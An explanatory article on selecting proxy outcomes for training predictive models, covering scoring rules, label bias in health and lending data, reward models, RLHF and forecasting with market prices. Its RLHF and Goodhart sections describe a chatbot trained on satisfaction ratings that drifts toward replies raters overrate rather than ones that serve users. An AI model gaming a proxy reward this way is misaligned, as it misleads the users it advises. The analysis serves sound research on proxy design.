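# Choosing reliable proxy outcomes as training objectives for predictive models

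## Targets, recorded outcomes and proxies

A predictive model estimates an unknown outcome from past cases whose outcomes are known. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to estimate who will need more care. To build one, a developer attaches an outcome to each past case and adjusts the model until its estimates come close to those outcomes. The model therefore learns to predict the attached outcome. This is often a stand-in for the outcome people want to know, because the real one is hard to measure, takes years to appear or is never recorded. A different stand-in may then be a better training objective, and researchers in statistics, medicine, online experiments and AI have all worked on how to choose it.

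The target is the outcome or quantity that people want the model to predict, whether or not anyone records it. The recorded outcome is the measurement of the target in the data. Machine learning researchers usually call it the label or the observed target. A proxy outcome, or proxy, is a different measurable event or quantity that a developer uses as the training objective in place of the recorded outcome.

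For a chatbot that advises people on what to buy, the target is whether its advice served the user. The recorded outcome is the rating from one to five that the user gives when the chat ends. Candidate proxies are other measures the company could train on instead, such as whether the user returned the product, a second rating a month later, or an expert's check of the advice against the product's specifications.

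In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a version of this case in which they could calculate the target. Each shopper chose one of three products or bought nothing. True utility was 0 for no purchase and −1 for a product that failed the shopper's requirement. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable option cost $400 gave a utility of 0.8. The satisfaction rating was a separate number, and training on it widened the gap between rating and utility. A real company has the ratings but not the true utilities, so it cannot measure this gap directly.

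Terms and symbols vary between papers. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) use Y* for the unobserved target and Y for the measurement a model trains on, which they call the proxy. Their examples include re-arrest as a proxy for recidivism, loan default for creditworthiness, and cost of care for medical need. By this usage, the end-of-chat rating is already a proxy. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) reverse the symbols in *proxymate*, a paper on checking proxies at Meta, using Y for the primary outcome and Y* for the proxy. Separate words for the recorded outcome and the proxy are useful because a developer gets the recorded outcome by default but has to look for a proxy.

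### How a model learns from outcomes

Training needs a loss function, a formula that assigns each estimate a penalty based on the outcome that followed. The training procedure adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. A common choice is squared error, (a − y)², where a is the estimate and y is the outcome.

Suppose that ten customers look identical in the data, and that the advice served seven of them (outcome 1) and failed three (outcome 0). The model has to give all ten the same estimate. The total penalty is 7(1 − a)² + 3a², which is smallest at a = 0.7, the average of the ten outcomes. The general rule follows from splitting the expected penalty for cases with features x into two parts:

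E[(Y − a)² | x] = Var(Y | x) + (a − E[Y | x])²

The variance of Y does not depend on the estimate a, so the best estimate is the conditional mean E[Y | x], the average outcome among cases with features x.

Minimizing absolute error, the distance between estimate and outcome, gives the median instead, which for the ten customers is 1. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how much the choice of loss function can matter by simulating a volatile asset price. A "statistician" who knows the process forecasts the true conditional mean each day, while a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. The pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because most days' values are low and a few large ones raise the average. Someone who changes the training objective should therefore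 check the loss function as well as the outcome.

If a developer trains a model on a proxy Z with squared error, the model learns the conditional mean E[Z | x]. Noise is error in the proxy that averages out over many cases. When it averages out among cases with the same features, it does not change the conditional mean, but the model needs more cases to estimate that mean accurately. Bias is error that does not average out, however many cases there are. If customers who buy expensive products tend to rate the chat generously to justify the expense, a model trained on ratings will learn the inflated ratings as if they reflected good advice.

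When a model outputs a probability, its loss function is called a scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) define proper scoring rules in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Let S(P, y) be the penalty for forecasting P when y happens, and let S(P, Q) be the penalty a forecaster who believes Q expects for forecasting P. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Under a strictly proper rule, forecasters expect a worse score if they report anything other than their true belief.

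The best-known example is the Brier score, (p − y)², which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 in search of a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 that a customer will keep a product. If the customer keeps it, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if not, it is 0.7² = 0.49. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises the expected score to 0.25, and so does hedging at 0.5. Absolute error, by contrast, rewards feigned certainty, because a forecast of 1 has an expected error of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for the honest forecast.

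The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and minimising its average in training is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting in statistics. All these rules reward honest probabilities only for the event they score. With enough data, a model that minimises the Brier score on five-star ratings will give accurate probabilities of a five-star rating, but these can still be poor estimates of whether the advice was good.

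### Two reasons to leave the recorded outcome

One reason to train on another event is that it is more reliable. A customer's rating of a chat depends on their mood and on how long the chat took, and many customers never give one. The company records returns in its accounts, and returning an item takes some effort, so customers seldom do it on a whim. Darmon and colleagues note that medical researchers turned to substitute outcomes partly because these can be less noisy than the primary one. At Meta, the usual obstacles were outcomes that took too long to mature, needed scarce human reviewers, were hard to detect, or barely responded to the changes under test.

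The other reason is that the outcome is recorded too early or covers too little. A customer who rates the chat before using the product can only say how they expect things to go, however careful they are. A rating collected a month later also reflects some of what happened after the chat. Later ratings are noisier, because fewer people will answer and some will have forgotten the advice, but a company may accept that to capture consequences beyond the conversation.

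The two reasons can lead to different choices of proxy. Returns are recorded reliably, but many disappointed customers keep what they bought. An expert auditor will catch a false claim about a television's resolution but may learn little about whether the buyer needed a television.

*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) distinguishes a proxy's performance, which is how accurately a model can predict it, from its relevance, which is how faithfully it represents the target. Ordinary testing measures performance. If nobody observes the target, no test on the data can measure relevance, and people have to judge it from their knowledge of the field. Performance and relevance can also conflict. Clinicians would like a warning of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, twelve hours before onset, but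 the signs are sparse that early, and a model that aims at three or six hours may be more useful. Developers can judge relevance much better when they can get validation data, which are cases with both the proxy and a trusted measurement of the target. For the chatbot, a few hundred audited chats could serve this purpose.

### Three uses of a proxy

How good a proxy has to be depends on what people do with the model.

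The simplest use of a proxy is to train a predictor, whose output is an estimate that someone reads. Bias is the main worry because the model reproduces it in its estimates. If customers rate the chat half a point too high on average, the model's estimates will also be half a point too high on average. Noise is a lesser problem, and more data can reduce its effect.

When a company uses predictions to make decisions, an error matters only if it changes a decision. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, give the example of a firm that sends an offer to a customer if the offer would raise the probability of a purchase by at least one percentage point. If the true effect is two points, a model that estimates nine still leads the firm to send the offer correctly, while a model that estimates half a point is much closer to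 the truth but leads the firm to withhold it. They conclude that a proxy can support decisions as well as the outcome of interest, or better, and they think this helps to explain why so many firms choose whom to target with models that do not estimate the offer's effect. However, a proxy that is wrong near the threshold would be a bad choice here, even if its average error is low.

The most demanding use of a proxy is to reward a policy, a system that chooses actions or outputs. Predicting ratings leaves the chats unchanged, but training the chatbot to get high ratings changes what it tells people and favours any kind of reply that the proxy overrates. An error that was rare in past chats can then become common. The proxy therefore has to remain reliable on the outputs that the policy will produce during training, which do not exist yet when the developer chooses the proxy.

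### Reward models and learning from human feedback

In practice people cannot score every output of a policy in training, so developers train a reward model to do it. Lambert (2025) describes the standard form in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns from many such choices to give each response a single score r, such that the probability of a person preferring response i to response j is 1/(1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. The loss is the logarithmic score of the model's prediction of the person's choice. The reward model therefore predicts human choices, and its prediction errors remain when developers use it as a reward, which is a more demanding role.

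Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model. Developers first train the language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit the reward model to them. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Lambert writes that the whole method relies on a proxy objective, because it assumes that the judgements of paid raters in a controlled setting match what users want. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. If a company used RLHF to train the shopping adviser on end-of-chat preferences, the reward would be two steps from the target, because it would estimate a judgement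 that the user made before trying the product.

Accuracy alone does not make a reward model useful. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly. This happens when it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce, which leaves the algorithm little signal to learn from. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time, other things equal. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, some proxy reward models gave better results than the true reward because their scores for the responses varied more. These findings concern training speed, and a proxy that trains a policy quickly can still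 train it toward the wrong outcome.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes this danger. Lambert quotes its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In this quotation, "target" means the measure people try to improve, which in model training is the proxy. In the extreme case, which developers call overoptimisation, further gains on the proxy leave the target no better or make it worse.

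### The order of the work

To choose a proxy, a developer first identifies what is wrong with the recorded outcome. If it is noisy, the developer can look for a steadier event that follows the same target. If it arrives too late, early measurements that predict it can serve instead. If the data do not cover some consequences, the options include later forecasts and judgements that people make after seeing how things turned out. There are usually several candidates, which the developer ranks on past data and then checks against a trusted measurement of the target. The developer must also decide how hard to optimise the chosen proxy, and a cautious one asks whether the model could move the proxy without improving the target.

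## Finding what is wrong with the recorded outcome

A recorded outcome can be wrong in several ways, and a proxy that fixes one fault may leave another. If a company averages several ratings of the same chat, it reduces the noise, but the ratings still come from people who have not yet used the product. A developer therefore needs to know how outcomes got into the data, and which are missing, before looking for a proxy.

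A quick way to start is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues applied to child welfare. The developer imagines a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly and asks what problems would remain. Better modelling cannot solve those problems, because they lie in the outcome itself.

Guerdan and colleagues offer a more systematic method, which starts with a causal diagram linking the features of a case, the decision somebody made about it, the target and the measurement of the target. The diagram also includes information that the decision-maker had but the data lack, such as what a patient said in the consulting room. The developer then looks for a link from the decision to the outcome. A model that estimates the nutritional content of food has no such link, because the estimate does not change the food, so the only concern is measurement error.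 Decisions about bail, loans and medical treatment do affect what happens next, so the developer also has to consider which outcomes the decision hid and which ones it changed.

### Noise

Noise shows up when repeated measurements of the same case disagree without any pattern. Suppose a company asks 200 customers to rate the same chat twice, a week apart. If many ratings move by a point, and about as many go up as down, the ratings are noisy.

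A pattern in the disagreements suggests bias instead. Guerdan and colleagues note that human annotators' labels can vary a great deal depending on who the annotators are and how the instructions describe the task. If older annotators consistently find a comment more toxic than younger ones do, hiring more people of the same age will not average out the difference. Annotators who share a mistaken rule will also agree with one another, so agreement does not prove that their labels are accurate.

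A developer with a noisy record can average several measurements or switch to an event that is recorded with less noise, though the new event may introduce some bias.

### Bias that differs between groups

Researchers call systematic error in the recorded outcome "label bias". A model can still rank people correctly if the record is wrong by the same amount for everyone, but errors that differ between groups can change the ranking.

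For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease, a short formula shows the effect. Let a be the false positive rate of the record, which is the share of healthy people it lists as ill. Let b be its false negative rate, the share of ill people it misses. The recorded rate of illness in a group is then

recorded rate = (1 − b) × true rate + a × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives

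true rate = (recorded rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

as long as a and b add up to less than 1.

Suppose that two groups both have a recorded rate of 0.20, and that the record wrongly marks 5% of healthy people in each group as ill (a = 0.05). In the first group, the record misses 30% of the people who are ill, so the true rate is 0.15/0.65, or 0.23. In the second group, it misses half of them, perhaps because the group's members see doctors less often, so the true rate is 0.15/0.45, or 0.33. A perfect predictor of the record would give both groups an average risk of 0.20 despite this difference. If the second group's recorded rate were 0.18, its true rate would be 0.29, but the same predictor would rank it below the first group.

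When a and b are the same in both groups, the group with the higher true rate also has the higher recorded rate, but the recorded gap is smaller than the true one. For example, if a is 0.05 and b is 0.30, a true gap of 10 percentage points is recorded as 6.5 points.

A developer cannot work out a and b from the record alone. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) shows that two facts from outside the record can be enough. If doctors know that certain patients do not have the disease, the share of them recorded as having it is a. If biopsies confirm that other patients do have it, the share of them recorded as having it is 1 − b. A reliable estimate of how common the disease is can replace either fact. The method assumes that the error rates are the same for everyone who received the same treatment, so a developer who suspects that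 they differ between groups would need such facts for each group.

A correction that uses bad estimates of the error rates can be worse than no correction. In a simulation of 60,000 cases in the same paper, models predicted what would happen without treatment. When a was 0.1 and b was 0.3, a model trained without correction was 68% accurate. Correcting with the true error rates raised accuracy to 73%, but correcting with estimated rates lowered it to 66%. When a was 0 and b was 0.4, correcting with estimated rates raised accuracy from 51% to 69%.

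A developer needs a second measurement of the target to detect this kind of bias. If people in one group do worse on this measurement than people in another group with the same recorded outcome, the record probably understates the first group's problems. A better proxy would have errors that do not depend on the group. For example, a blood test that a clinic gives to everyone could replace a diagnosis that depends on who sees a doctor.

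### Outcomes recorded only for selected people

A lender learns who repays only among the people it lent to, and a court learns who is re-arrested only among the defendants it released. Researchers call this selective labels. It is easy to spot because the outcome is missing for everyone who received a particular decision, such as being refused a loan. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help.

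The selected people may differ from the rest in ways that the data do not show. Suppose loan officers turn down most applicants who have no savings, but approve a few whose employers vouch for them in person. Those few repay reliably. If the data omit these recommendations, a model will learn that applicants without savings are good risks. Guerdan and colleagues warn that the usual methods of causal inference cannot fully repair the data when decision-makers relied on unrecorded information that also affects the outcome.

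The best proxy here is an outcome that exists whatever the decision was, such as whether an applicant keeps up with rent and phone bills. Experts' judgements can also serve as labels. Guerdan and colleagues describe a method by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues that uses the experts' decision in cases where experts decide consistently, and the recorded outcome in all others. It works only if experts who agree are also right. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in how many people decision-makers accept, since the lenient ones provide outcomes for people whom stricter colleagues would have turned away. A lender can also approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accept the losses in exchange for the data.

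### Outcomes changed by treatment

Predictions often lead to treatment, and treatment changes the outcome. Suppose that 40% of a group of patients would have a medical crisis next year without extra care, and 10% would have one with it. If the hospital gives them all extra care, the recorded rate will be 10%. A model trained on these data will rate the patients as low-risk, and a hospital that trusts the model will withdraw the care that lowered their risk. Guerdan and colleagues cite research showing that such models underestimate risk for the high-risk people who respond best to treatment.

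A warning sign is that people with the same features have different outcomes depending on whether they received the treatment. Another is that recorded risk falls at the point where a programme starts to enrol people.

What the model should predict depends on the decision. An organisation deciding whom to help needs to know what would happen to each person without help, while one deciding whom to give a loan or release on bail needs to know what each person would do if they got it. Nobody records these outcomes for everyone, so the developer has to estimate them from similar people who received the relevant decision. This works only if every kind of person had some chance of receiving that decision and the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. A developer who doubts that these conditions hold can look for an event that happens before treatment begins to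 predict instead.

Treatment can also change the errors in the record. *Counterfactual Prediction* gives the example of a patient who is left out of a care programme and has an undiagnosed heart attack. In the programme, the patient would have avoided the heart attack but been wrongly diagnosed with one. For this patient, the programme would appear from the record to cause heart attacks when it actually prevents them.

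### Delay

A recorded outcome can also be misleading because the true outcome takes time to appear, a problem the causal diagram does not cover. A mortgage lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, so last year's loans show few defaults however risky they are. A default rate that keeps rising as loans age is a sign of this problem. If the developer counts recent loans as successes, the model will learn that the newest kinds of borrower are the safest, but if those loans are left out, it will learn from old lending conditions. A missed payment in the first few months could serve as an earlier proxy.

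### The health-cost label

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of a faulty label. It examined one of the commercial algorithms that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, without the patient's race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. Health systems then treated the prediction as a measure of medical need.

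The researchers had the algorithm's inputs and scores as well as the patients' later health and costs, which outsiders rarely get. Their sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored in the top 3%. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

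At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care in the following year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The fault was in using cost as the label, because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons given in the study include practical barriers to getting care, discrimination and distrust of the health system.

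To estimate how many patients this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which is not available to any model in advance.

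They then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different outcome. They counted costs from emergency visits and hospital stays as avoidable, and chronic conditions as active if they flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest. Its middle columns give these patients' share of all costs or conditions.

| Outcome used for training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
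|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained on, but none did badly on the others. The models differed much more in which patients they selected, and the share of Black patients among those selected almost doubled between the first model and the last. A developer who looked only at accuracy might have considered the three labels nearly interchangeable.

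Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked people at random among those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The new label reduced one measure of bias by 84%, with the same predictors and training method.

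Cost was an understandable choice of label, because the programme was partly meant to save money and costs are well measured and easy to get from insurance claims. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the cost label would have passed a conventional validity check. That is plausible for a check of overall accuracy, but comparing the health of Black and White patients with equal scores exposed the fault.

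Treatment effects also distort the cost label. Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed it as a yes-or-no measure of medical need. Among patients outside the programme, its false positive rate was 0.37 and its false negative rate was 0.39. Among enrolled patients, the rates were 0.64 and 0.13, which is consistent with closer supervision increasing spending at the same level of need. The programme enrolled only 1.3% of the original sample, so the difference hardly affects the overall error rates, but it would matter a great deal to a hospital deciding which patients should stay in the programme.

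### Reported pain instead of radiologists' grades

In the cost study, the better label was a more direct measure of health. A 2021 study of knee pain, by a team that included Obermeyer, replaced experts' grades with patients' own reports. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, using a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Many researchers had concluded that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress, but the grades could also have been missing a cause inside it.

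The team trained a neural network to predict the pain a patient reported in each knee from the X-ray alone. They used X-rays from 4,172 patients who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, with 2,877 patients for training and 1,295 for testing. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than those of other patients, nearly all of whom were white. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grades explained 9% of it. Adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it to 6.1 points, so they explained 43%. The predictions also explained 32% of the gap between income groups, while the grades explained 16%.

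Although mood, stress and many other things affect reported pain, the network received only the X-ray, so it could learn only the part of the pain label that goes with something visible in the image. Pain from other causes acted mostly as noise. One danger was that the network would infer race from the X-ray and predict more pain for Black patients on that basis. The researchers found that its predictions still tracked pain after they controlled for race and income, and that within racial groups it predicted pain better than the grades did.

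The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. Networks trained on a diverse set of patients explained on average 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did. A network trained on the same number of patients, none of them Black, explained only 2.3 times as much.

The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it used. They estimated that replacing the grades with its predictions would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%, but they had no data on whether those patients would benefit from an operation.

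### When the replacement is also biased

The new labels are proxies too. A count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and people who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses. Patients may also describe the same pain differently. Replacing one biased label with another could hide the problem instead of solving it.

Obermeyer and colleagues accept that there is no single, precise way to measure health and that every label has benefits and drawbacks. They found the same racial gap in blood tests and blood pressure readings as in diagnoses. If unequal access to care causes doctors to miss more illness in Black patients, a count of diagnoses understates their need, and the true gap is larger than the one the study found. The objection therefore gives reason to expect that the new label did not correct enough of the bias, but little reason to keep the old one.

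When there is no better label to switch to, a developer can improve a model by leaving out some of its features, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. Their main example is a model that uses arrests to predict crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences to build up an arrest record there. Yet that person is more likely to be arrested again. Including the neighbourhood therefore makes the model better at predicting future arrests but worse at predicting future crime.

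A general rule has been proved for models whose predictions are linear in the feature in question. If, among people who are alike in every other respect, the feature rises with the recorded outcome but falls with the target, or the reverse, leaving it out reduces the squared error on the target. If the record differs from the target only by independent noise, extra features generally help, as most developers assume.

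Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of the health-cost data that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained two models to predict costs, one with all 150 predictors and the other with the 128 that remained after removing past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and more Black patients. The knee study may have benefited from a similar restriction, because a network given only X-rays has few ways to learn about influences on pain outside the knee.

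The rule's weakness is that it depends on how a feature relates to the target, which the developer usually cannot observe, so in the crime example the researchers had to simulate offending. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere, but hurt when they assumed a strong enough link in the opposite direction.

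Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied how bias in a label reaches a model's predictions in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, raised the men's scores and lowered the women's by an average of b points each, and trained models on the altered scores. The models used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. Applicants' gender was not given to the models, but the embeddings revealed it almost perfectly. In theory, about 91% of the added gap of 2b points should reach the predictions, and the measured bias broadly followed this estimate.

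*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) similarly reports that, across several datasets, label bias did more harm when the features revealed which group people belonged to. In two datasets whose features revealed little about group membership, even the maximum label bias made no significant difference to the paper's measure of fairness.

Isley and colleagues propose replacing the embeddings with scores on hundreds of criteria experts consider relevant, such as grades in particular courses. A language model reads each application and assigns the scores. Models trained on these scores reduced the disparities between groups and chose better-qualified students. The test uses the officers' original scores as the truth, so it shows that the method removes bias the researchers added. That bias may be simpler than the bias in real records.

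A difference in how a model treats two groups is not enough to show that the recorded outcome is at fault. In the same study, before the researchers added any bias, the model already favoured applications that they had edited to look female, by 0.64 points with a margin of 0.56. A model with more information about applicants showed almost no such preference, so the likely cause was missing features rather than biased scores.

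How a developer can handle a doubtful proxy depends on why the target is missing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates targets that nobody can observe, such as all the crimes a person commits, from those that are hard to collect, such as a detailed assessment of a patient's health needs. For the second kind, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring the target for a small group of people, which may be too small to train a model on but large enough to compare candidate proxies.

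If nobody can observe the target, the developer can try a range of assumptions and see whether the conclusion changes. In the earlier example of two groups with a recorded rate of 0.20, the developer might assume that the record misses between 35% and 55% of the ill people in the second group. That group's true rate would then be between 0.25 and 0.38. Even the lower figure is above the first group's 0.23, so the developer can conclude that the second group has a higher rate of illness without knowing how many cases the record missed.

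## Training on a steadier proxy when outcomes are noisy

A model can be slow to learn a probability from outcomes, even when they are recorded accurately. Suppose it has to estimate the chance that a die will show a six. Each roll gives it a 1 or a 0, and neither is close to 1/6. After 100 rolls, the share of sixes will typically be off by almost four percentage points. If someone who had examined the die estimated the chance at 0.17, the model could learn more from that one number than from all 100 rolls.

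Elections, mergers and product launches pose the same problem, made harder because nobody can repeat them. The target is the probability of the event given what people knew at the time of the forecast, and the outcome is a very noisy measurement of that probability. A less noisy proxy, such as a betting market price, may be a better training objective if its bias is small enough.

### When an unbiased proxy saves data

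Because squared error leads a model to the conditional mean, a proxy Z with E[Z | x] = E[Y | x] for every x has the same best forecast as the outcome. The same is true of the logarithmic score. For a proxy with values between 0 and 1 and a mean of m among cases with features x, the expected penalty for a forecast of a is

−m log a − (1 − m) log(1 − a)

which is smallest at a = m. Only the proxy's mean appears in this formula, so its noise affects only how many cases the model needs.

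Suppose 30% of customers with certain features return a product. Experts who read these customers' chats estimate the probability of a return, and their estimates average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance of one expert's estimate is 0.01, while the variance of one customer's outcome is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The average of ten estimates is therefore as precise as the average of 210 outcomes.

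The means have to match for every kind of case, though, not only overall. Experts who overestimate returns of televisions and underestimate returns of shoes could be right on average and still train a model that is wrong about both. The result also fails under absolute error, because the model then learns to predict the median, which is 0 for the customers' outcomes but about 0.3 for the experts' estimates.

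In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) used the equal-mean result to score forecasters before the outcome is known. Someone who forecasts whether people will reach Mars by 2030 would otherwise wait years for a score. The paper's quadratic proxy score is 1 − (y − z)², where y is the forecast and z is the proxy, and higher scores are better. Witkowski and colleagues prove that this score is strictly proper if and only if the proxy's expected value equals the event's true probability.

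Witkowski and colleagues tested the score on data from the Good Judgment Project, which collected forecasts of world events for the US intelligence community. The proxy was the crowd's average forecast, pushed further towards 0 or 1 (an average of 0.7 became 0.84) because each forecaster has only part of the available information. They used the proxy score and a score based on outcomes to pick the better of two forecasters, and judged which forecaster was better by the outcomes of 30 other questions. With up to four questions, the proxy score did slightly better than the outcome score, but with more questions the outcome score did better. At 30 questions, they estimate that the proxy score picked the better forecaster 73% of the time and the outcome score 82%. They suggest that the proxy was slightly biased, which would explain the pattern, since extra questions reduce noise but not bias.

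### How much bias is worth accepting

A short calculation shows when a biased proxy is still the better choice. Suppose that a model learns from n comparable events, each with probability p. If it averages their outcomes, its estimate has no bias, and its mean squared error is

p(1 − p)/n

Now suppose that it averages a proxy whose values are too high by c on average and vary around that level with variance v. The mean squared error is then

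c² + v/n

The second term shrinks as n grows and the first does not. The two labels are equally good when

n = (p(1 − p) − v)/c²

With p = 0.3, c = 0.05 and v = 0.01, this gives n = (0.21 − 0.01)/0.0025 = 80, so the proxy is better only with fewer than 80 comparable events. At 10 events, the typical error (root mean squared error) is 14.5 percentage points for outcomes and 5.9 for the proxy. At 1,000 events, it is 1.4 points for outcomes and 5.0 for the proxy.

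The crossover depends heavily on the bias. It falls to 20 events if c is 0.10 and rises to 320 if c is 0.025. It also depends on how uncertain the events are. Outcomes hardly vary for events with a probability of 0.02, so with the original c and v, the proxy loses its advantage after about four events. If the proxy is noisier than the outcome, it is never the better training target.

The formula treats the errors in different proxy values as independent. If traders in every market are too optimistic in the same month, their shared error will not average out over that month's markets, so it counts as bias for a model trained on those markets.

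It is hard to say what n is for a real forecasting model. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) note that the United States elects a president once every four years, under different circumstances each time. A training set of thousands of questions may therefore contain very few that help predict a presidential election. They recommend using market prices as labels when similar events are rare and outcomes when they are common.

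They also simulated an event that depends on an intermediate step, such as a space launch that depends on an earlier test. Averaged market forecasts were closer to the true probability when there were few simulated events, and averaged outcomes were closer when there were many. When the market was more biased, it took fewer events for outcomes to become more accurate than forecasts. Lee and colleagues chose the amounts of noise and bias, so the simulation illustrates the tradeoff between them but doesn't show how many events this would take in real markets.

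### Market prices as labels

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained language models on such prices and concluded that the prices work better as labels than final outcomes do.

The data were the 512 most-traded yes-or-no markets on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. The models were small versions of Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each market, a model received the question, the settlement rules and a short news summary, and wrote several forecasts. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the rewards of forecasts on the same question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward was the logarithmic score, calculated with the market price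 in place of the outcome.

The table gives each model's average score, with scores closer to zero being better. Levy tested the models on the last 128 markets, which they had not seen before making those forecasts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, received the same summaries but no further training.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −1.661 | −0.415 |
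| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | – |

All three trained models beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eight of the 1,024 summaries that Levy prepared for this and a related experiment contained the market price or a figure close to it. Those eight could explain at most 0.04 of the gap, which was 0.2 to 0.3. Claude improved much more than the trained models did with longer summaries, so the trained models' advantage may be limited to cases with little information.

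A more serious limitation is that the scores measure agreement with market prices, so a model that reproduced all of the traders' mistakes would get the best possible score. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to imitate a market from a few hundred examples, but not that it predicts events better than Claude does.

To compare this with training on outcomes, Levy trained models on resolved questions from two other forecasting sites, Manifold and Metaculus. These models ended up answering 50% to every question. However, they also had to look up their own information in old versions of Wikipedia articles, so the labels were not the only difference between the experiments.

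Levy made a cleaner comparison in a simulation, training the 1.5-billion-parameter model in three ways on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In the first, the model was rewarded for getting close to the true answer. In the second, the true answer was replaced by a random label of 0 or 100, so that a problem with the answer 60 had a 60% chance of the label 100. In the third, the model was rewarded only for using the correct format, which gave it no information about the answers. After 512 examples, the model gave the exact answer to about 75% of problems when trained on true answers and 67.5% when trained on format alone, but only 65% when trained on random labels, slightly worse than with no information about the answers.

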